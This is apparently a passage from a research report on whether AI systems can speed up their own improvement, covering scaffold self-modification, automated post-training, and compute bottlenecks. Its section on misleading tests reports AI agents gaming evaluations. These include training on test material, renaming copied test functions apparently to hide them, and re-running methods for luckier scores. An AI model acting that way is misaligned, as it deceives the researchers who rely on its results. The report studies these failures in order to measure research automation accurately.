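|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3 | 78.3 | 10.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
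| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction, ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Every gain survived the change of model, and several grew, which is good evidence that the searches found more than tricks for one model. But with the original scaffolds (the "before" column), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the model it replaced, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below the weaker V4-Flash. The simplest explanation is that the original scaffolds suited the new models badly, so part of each gain came from removing an obstacle, as on ARC-AGI-3. A fairer baseline would be the plain scaffold a competent developer would set up for the new model.

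Changing the tasks is a harsher test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin system, chooses which agent to modify based on how well that agent's descendants have done. In a search on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, it raised the Qwen model's score by 27 points. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems from real software, the same scaffold lowered the score from 16.7% to 13.3%. The Mendel scaffold raised it to 26.7%.

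Later models have also made earlier scaffolds unnecessary. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Qwen model scored 68.3% on SWE-bench Verified before any search began, well above the 50% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 rounds with a 2024 model. The size of the lead is uncertain because the two groups used different samples of tasks and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. Step-by-step prompting also became unnecessary once reasoning models learned through RL to reason step by step.

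A model can't always learn to match a scaffold's results without the scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), student models the same size as the scaffolded teacher performed worse than it did. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The mathematical explanation depends on an unproven assumption, NL ⊄ TC⁰. Roughly, it means that some searches, such as finding out whether a route connects two points in a network, need more successive steps than a circuit of fixed depth can perform. A model that answers briefly has the same limit, but a scaffold can avoid it by carrying out the search step by step. Larger models that reason at length can therefore learn to do much of a scaffold's work themselves, while small, fast models may still need the scaffold.

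### Whether better scaffolds speed up the next improvement

Evidence from speed tests is thin. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a weak form of the test. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, did all the rewriting. That version improved in early rounds, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving, apparently because better agents made better changes. This shows that self-modification delayed the flattening, but not that progress accelerated. A run took about two weeks, and it is unknown whether a longer one would have kept improving.

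*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case that matters for an explosion, because its tasks were AI research and every agent had a fixed dollar budget. The system it describes, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites of a research agent's scaffold in eight days and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. The rate of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended work, also fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of programming tasks.

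However, in the main run, Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every rewrite, rather than the improved agents themselves. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the discovered agents, it also produced rewrites that passed the test. They couldn't show that it was better than the human-built agent, because the results were too noisy and repeating the runs would have cost too much. The most relevant experiment so far is therefore inconclusive about compounding.

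The timing of the seven gains doesn't settle whether they compound or get used up either. They came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. If someone scored 100 unrelated agents in random order, about four after the first would set a new record on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.19), although nothing was learned along the way. The three runs of AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The comparison is crude, because some rewrites didn't work at all and the starting agent wasn't a random draw. The results on new benchmarks also show that the gains were more than lucky scores. But a long search through a fixed pool of ideas would produce a similar number of improvements, at similarly lengthening intervals. The agent from step 47 also did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, so later gains on the selection tasks didn't always carry over.

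If improvements build on one another, a search that keeps revising its best agents should beat one that only tries many small changes. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran both kinds of search twelve times and scored the results on problems that neither had used. The shallow search tested 96 changes to a simple scaffold, each made of at most two edits. They also used its results to fit a rule for predicting which changes would help. The deeper search then started from the original scaffold and, for 24 steps, used that rule to choose among changes to the best agents it had found so far.

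| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Best of the 96 shallow changes | 85.1% | 60.6% |
| Result of the deeper search | 86.6% | 65.2% |

On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the deeper search scored 1.5 points higher than the best shallow change, which is within the noise. On Polyglot it scored 4.6 points higher. Building on earlier changes may therefore help on some tasks, though the deeper search also had more test problems for picking its winner. Liu and colleagues reported a much larger gain on Polyglot, from 50.8% to 93.2% with their Qwen model, but with a different starting agent and few repeated runs.

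The spread between the twelve runs also shows why speed tests need so many runs. On Polyglot, the average gain was 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 4. A scaffold that made the search a tenth more effective would add about 0.8 points, and telling that apart from chance would take roughly 200 runs with each scaffold. An experiment of the usual size would therefore miss a 1.1-fold gain per cycle, even though that would be enough to compound into something large.

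*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer signal by making the improvement procedure itself editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine decided what each agent should work on next. In the new system, an agent can rewrite that routine along with the rest of its code. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. The researchers then moved agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics to the unrelated task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agents were still good at generating improvements there, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that does the task. So a better procedure for making improvements can carry over to a new task. But the model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed, and the researchers say they have not established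 self-accelerating improvement.

### Frozen models and new openings

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. It hypothesizes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set even when the model is frozen, for instance because a new tool makes further tools possible. It proposes to test this by varying the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. The results so far don't show whether the set keeps growing. The model still has to understand each failure and write each fix, and no scaffold has been shown to raise that ability indefinitely. Improving one component alone tends to produce a temporary spurt of improvement.

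Real developers don't freeze the model, though, and a stronger model may make new scaffolds useful. Davidson and colleagues observed that many improvements worked only once models were large enough. Compaction, for example, is valuable for a model that can work for days but would be pointless for one that loses track of its task after ten steps. Stronger models also write better scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained far more from scaffolds that stronger models had built for it than from those it built for itself. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore have its best model write scaffolds for thousands of copies of a cheaper one, but this improvement depends on having the better model first.

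Absorption also doesn't prove that a scaffold's gain failed to compound. Suppose a scaffold makes AI researchers 1.2 times as productive for six months, and they finish the next model a month early. If the new model doesn't need the scaffold, a carry-over test will show no gain, even though the scaffold sped up the next improvement. Researchers can also train the new model on work the old one did in the scaffold, in which case absorption is one way the gain gets passed on.

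Scaffolds can also be improved faster than models can be trained. The Mendel search on SWE-bench ran for 96 hours on eight chips, or about 770 GPU-hours, whereas the longest RL run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that builds new tools for itself during a task, without a separate search. If such gains compound, they could go through many cycles between training runs.

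AI companies are in the best position to run this test. A company could leave some of its research agents on last quarter's scaffold, give the rest the new one, and hold the model, the chips and the type of project constant. It could compare how much compute each group used per improvement that made it into the next model. Each comparison would measure the productivity gain from one scaffold, and repeating it every quarter would show whether the gains were holding steady or shrinking.

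## How to establish which parts of AI research can be automated

Better scaffolds and environments can feed back into research only through the tasks that AI can do without people. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI, working alone, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. A company might still employ people after that point, for instance because of regulation. The definition covers quality, independence and cost, but most tests of AI's research ability measure only one or two of these. Agents are also much better at some parts of research than at others, so it helps to assess each part separately.

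Post-training research involves roughly five tasks:

| Task | Cost of checking success | Length of one trial | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | High, because its value shows only after the work is done | Weeks or months | High |
| Building data and graders | Low for whether a task is solvable, high for whether training on it helps broadly | Minutes to days | Medium to high |
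| Writing code | Low, because tests run automatically | Minutes | Low if the goal is fixed |
| Running trials toward a set target | Low if the target is a number | Minutes to days | Low to medium |
| Reading results | Low for ruling out luck, high for whether a gain holds at larger scale | Hours to months | High |

These rough ratings suggest that agents should do best at writing code and running trials, but those tasks may take up less of a researcher's time than one would expect. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One spent about 25 hours on a change that cut training time by 0.7%, including about 20 hours looking for an idea, mostly in directions that didn't work out, and 3 to 5 hours tuning. Writing the code took very little time, so an agent that did only the coding would have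 saved almost no time.

### Optimizing code toward a fixed target

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task stayed the same, so comparing the models is informative. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup for real training.

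METR tested AI agents on a task with little inefficiency left to remove. The task was a speedrun in which contestants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR gave six models the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds as a starting point. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 in total on tokens and experiments over five days.

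METR summarized the results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR used the interviews and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record to estimate that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it re-ran their final code. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table gives the results for the two best.

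| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-running | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain. The speedups are small and do not depend on that cost. At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human labour would buy a speedup of about 4%. The agents' contributions are worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human labour if only the changes the maintainer would accept are counted.

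METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have found much larger gains. It also tested agents only on their own, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, a company can't get ten times the gain by running it ten times. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, which partly inspired METR's measure, explains why: agents can find only some kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lowest apples.

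Suppose an orchard has 1,000 apples, of which agents can reach 100 and a person can reach all. Each apple costs an agent $10 to pick and a person $50. After each has spent $1,000, the agent has picked all 100 apples it can reach and the person has picked 20. The person catches up after spending $5,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A second agent doesn't help, because it can reach only the same 100 apples.

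Now suppose people had already picked half the apples at every height. The agent can find only 50, but the person has to search twice as long and pays $100 per apple, so the person still matches the agent at $5,000. If agents had picked half of the low apples instead, the person's costs would hardly change, and the horizon would fall to about $2,600. In the model, then, earlier work changes how agents compare with people only if agents did it. METR's figures may therefore be a little low, because agents had already contributed to the record it started from.

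The agents' results roughly fit the model. They made quick gains and then slowed, and they spent much of their effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few choices. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. There were exceptions. GPT-5.5 timed the steps of its training runs, found that loading data was slow, and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch. The newest models' results also kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding a similar amount.

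A software-only explosion depends more on how many improvements agents can find than on how fast they find them. Thousands of cheap agents on a fixed stock of chips would soon use up the improvements they can find, unless those improvements helped produce a model that could find others. METR expects its measure to stop working if agents' gains no longer diminish faster than people's, because the curves for agents and people would then never cross and agents would be better value at any budget.

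### Post-training a model from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger part of the research process. Each agent received a small model that had only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It had to find or make its own data and write its own training code. Four small models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations.

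The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers correctly. Even without post-training, the models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily and to find further progress much harder.

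Agents passed 30% within months, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists scores of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, compared with about one-third for Opus 4.6. Sol's models scored higher than the developers' versions at calling software functions (94% to 85%) but far lower in creative writing (26% to 70%) and competition mathematics (7.5% to 29%). The developers had a harder task, because each had to produce one model that does many things well, while the agents trained a separate model for each benchmark. However, Rank and colleagues note that developers use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, while the agents had ten.

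The agents that Rank and colleagues tested seldom reconsidered their approach. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and then kept revising the data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, with Opus 4.6 using it in 3% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 in 33%.

The *TrainExplorer* system is designed to correct this habit. It gives agents a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from, and lets them change only one component per experiment so that they can tell what caused a gain. With the model GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0%, versus 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. In a test on one of the small models, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6. Both aids guide what the agents try and how they read the results, so the scaffold's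 designers supplied some of the judgement that the agents lacked.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents can do useful post-training research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier work, propose a method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model.

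The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

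For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 scored methods.

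A second comparison is a better test of judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. When a trial takes half an hour, testing many ordinary ideas can apparently make up for not having a good one. If each trial took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to test 150 methods, and a good first idea would matter much more.

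Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to AI improving its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet could change only the data, and the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix.

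### Choosing directions and judging results

Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly, by searching real work sessions for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Across 129 moments, it preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

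Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had room to do better. On 127 others where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would win half of all research decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' choices were weak (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% = 50%). Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice led but had to guess where the model's would have led. The increase between models is better evidence than either percentage alone.

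In another Anthropic experiment, agents ran a whole project on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

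Agents have done worse when experts decide whether to accept the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers they produced. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used older models to attempt four machine-learning papers, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. Six projects are too few to give a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in the table above, because the agents in the first study could write and run the code but did not produce research that the original authors accepted.

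Bad research can also look convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, so agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Capability research is less exposed to this problem because a false finding should eventually come to light when a new model fails to improve, though the company may have paid for a large training run by then.

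### How such tests can mislead

Agents sometimes raise a score without doing the research. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score but also the most flags for training on test material, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the untrained model's score, but their judge, a language model, may have missed some. Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods in their experiments. In most of these cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

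Luck can inflate results even without cheating. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. The remedy is to retest the winner on something that wasn't used to choose it, as Chen and colleagues did with their behaviour audits. A similar bias affects published examples of AI contributions to research. People report successes more often than failures, as METR points out, so a list of successes can't show how often agents succeed or what resources the failures used.

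An agent may also remember the answer. METR initially started some runs from a 2024 speedrun record, and Claude Opus 4.7 said it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and added methods from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of practice tasks in automated post-training. Agents trained on them might score higher on PostTrainBench either because they have improved at post-training in general or because they have improved only at ten-hour projects on small models.

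People often do much of the research before a test begins. Chen and colleagues chose the faults and the models, and checked every benchmark before using it. When they let agents optimize a single benchmark, the resulting method did not generalize. The agents' success therefore depended on a set of graders that people had carefully assembled. A claim of automation is easier to judge if we know who chose the question, who built the grader and who decided which result to report.

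### Whether post-training is easier to automate than pretraining

METR expects improvements in post-training to be relatively cheap to check, whereas the effect of a new pretraining method on a frontier model may stay unclear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on compute. A developer can also test many post-training recipes on one finished base model, but has to restart training to test most pretraining changes.

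At small scale, however, pretraining can be cheaper than post-training. An 85-second pretraining speedrun on eight chips uses about 0.19 GPU-hours and costs around 50 cents at the rental prices Rank and colleagues assume. One trial in Chen and colleagues' experiments uses more than twice as much chip time. Khatri and colleagues' first RL trials took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, or roughly $10,000 at the same prices. Pretraining also has a simpler target, because loss on unseen text is a single number that improves gradually, whereas post-training has to improve many behaviours at once, and fixing one can make another worse.

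This helps to explain why agents have had some of their clearest successes in speeding up small pretraining runs. By April 2026, METR (2026) had listed four recent speedrun contributions credited to AI agents. Such work can matter for much larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that people first developed for the speedrun, is now widely used. But nobody has shown that the agents' contributions help with larger models.

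The evidence that post-training is easier to automate is therefore strongest for supervised fine-tuning of small models on a fixed benchmark. It is much weaker for RL, which produced a large share of the gains since 2024 but which agents rarely attempted in PostTrainBench. Comparing RL recipes also takes long trials. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with faults that appear only when a model works for days, because each test would take so long that agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

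## How to estimate whether experiments hold research back

Even an AI system that could do every research task would have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, because researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new training method will help. Every experiment takes chip time. If its stock of chips stayed fixed, a company could gain a million AI researchers and have no more chip time for experiments than before. Sceptics of a software-only intelligence explosion argue that this shortage would then limit how fast research advances. They expect the problem to get worse over time, because later improvements take more experiments to find.

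Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Here the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute E, both set to 1 at today's level, and Y is the pace of software progress relative to today's:

Y = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiments. The formula gives experiments (E) and labour (L) equal weights of one half. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L.

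Suppose automation raises labour 100-fold while experiment compute stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the pace of research is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. At σ = 1, the pace is the square root of 100, or 10. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
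| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling that adding labour cannot raise. Researchers at Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that a software explosion with the same σ would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, reconstructs the argument and disputes it. With σ near 0.7 and equal weights, the pace could never exceed about six times today's. Other estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

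The result also depends on the weight given to each input. If companies spend their money well, an input's share of spending indicates its weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third on labour, a 100-fold increase in labour multiplies output by 1.5, 4.6 and 16 for σ of 0.5, 1 and 2, compared with 2, 10 and 30 under equal weights.

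### Estimates from what companies buy

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ using data from AI companies. They imagine an AI system that fully replaces human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than improvements get harder to find. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. An explosion would then require each improvement to make later ones so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

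Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ is the strength of that response:

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 100 times as much per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 3.2 times as much, σ is 0.5.

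Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wage data came from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for some years, OpenAI. They filled the gaps with data from job postings, visa records and salary websites.

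They estimated σ in two ways. The first uses compute itself as the input, and the second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Under the second method, a chip-hour yields less research as models grow, because ideas have to be tested on larger models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this constant factor doesn't change the estimate of σ.

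| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu treat −0.10 as zero with some statistical error. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

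The two versions disagree because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could easily replace people. But a near-frontier experiment got more expensive, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments too, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

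Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this holds only for the second column. In the first column, adjusting the compute prices gives an estimate of 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onward in that column is less than one standard error above 1. The finding that labour easily replaces compute is therefore less secure than the headline estimate of 2.58 makes it look.

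The second column has a different weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not bias the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

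That assumption is a major reason the estimated σ is near zero. If experiments became vastly more expensive while their number stayed the same and headcounts grew only moderately, companies must have needed people and experiments in nearly fixed proportions. But if companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments as the price rose, they were replacing experiments with people, and the true σ is higher.

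Whitfill and Wu also caution that the headcounts include product and operations staff, that the model treats all researchers as equally good, and that most of the variation in the data comes from growth in training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence a year later and called the findings inconclusive. They added that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, which is the point on which the two versions differ.

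### How companies divide their research compute

A few better figures on research compute exist. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, OpenAI's 2024 accounts showed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which puts research compute spending for 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

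Final runs cost only about $500 million, so most of the spending listed as training in OpenAI's accounts can't have been for final runs. How OpenAI separates training from research is unknown, so the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used is hard to interpret. If everything outside the final runs counts as research, the ratio of research to final runs in 2024 was about nine to one.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research on video.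 At all three companies, the remaining compute includes synthetic data generation and the training of unreleased models, as well as experiments.

On these figures, a company with a fixed stock of chips could gain only a limited amount by moving them from final training runs to other work. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, the compute for everything else would have risen by only 11%. The number of experiments a company can run depends much more on their size. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for the year's final runs nine times over, for 900 trials each costing a hundredth as much as those runs combined, or for 9,000 each costing a thousandth as much.

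Labour could also get more out of the same chips. The spending figures count chip time, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments use it less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between trials and jobs fail. They assume chips achieve 15 to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and fine-tuning, and less in RL. Going from 15% to 35% would let the same chips do 2.3 times as much work. AI engineers could probably make such gains, but only up to the chips' maximum speed.

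AI systems that do research need chips to run, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't disclose how large the share had become, so the effect on experiments is unknown.

A large budget for experiments shows that companies find them worth buying at current prices. That is true in every row of the first table, so it doesn't by itself show that σ is low. To estimate σ, we need to know how the budget changes when labour becomes abundant.

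### What changes with post-training

Whitfill and Wu's data end just as companies were moving effort into post-training, where experiments often need far less compute. A leading company's chips could run more half-hour fine-tuning trials like those of Chen and colleagues than its people could design, so additional labour would help a lot. RL trials need far more compute, even on small models.

The saving is smaller if results hold only on a nearly finished frontier model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It compares ordinary models with versions fine-tuned before RL to be more or less likely to produce the desired output. With a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, RL succeeded on the version made more likely to produce that output and failed completely on the version made less likely to produce it. So the same training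 can look useful or useless depending on what the model could already do.

Model size has a similar effect. Before RL, the ordinary Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters produced the desired output 3.5% of the time, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so only 0.3% of the time. If each question gets 16 attempts and all questions are equally hard, the larger model would succeed at least once on 43% of the questions and the smaller model on 5%. The smaller model would produce almost no successes for RL to reinforce, so a researcher who tried a new method on it might reject one that works on the larger model.

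There is also evidence that small RL runs can predict larger ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to the errors models made on mathematics problems during RL. The fit predicted how efficiently larger models would learn, and the rest of a run from its early part. It also held for Meta's Llama 3 models. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains shrank with size, so a straight-line extrapolation from small models would overestimate how efficiently the largest ones learn.

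Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. also checked their curves, but only up to about twice the compute used for fitting, a modest test. A company that wanted to run a thousand times as many experiments would need trials a thousandth the size of the full run. Its researchers also need to know which of two methods will be better at full size, which is harder than predicting the progress of one. Fitting a curve to each method can show that one has a low ceiling, if the trials are long enough for the curves to bend.

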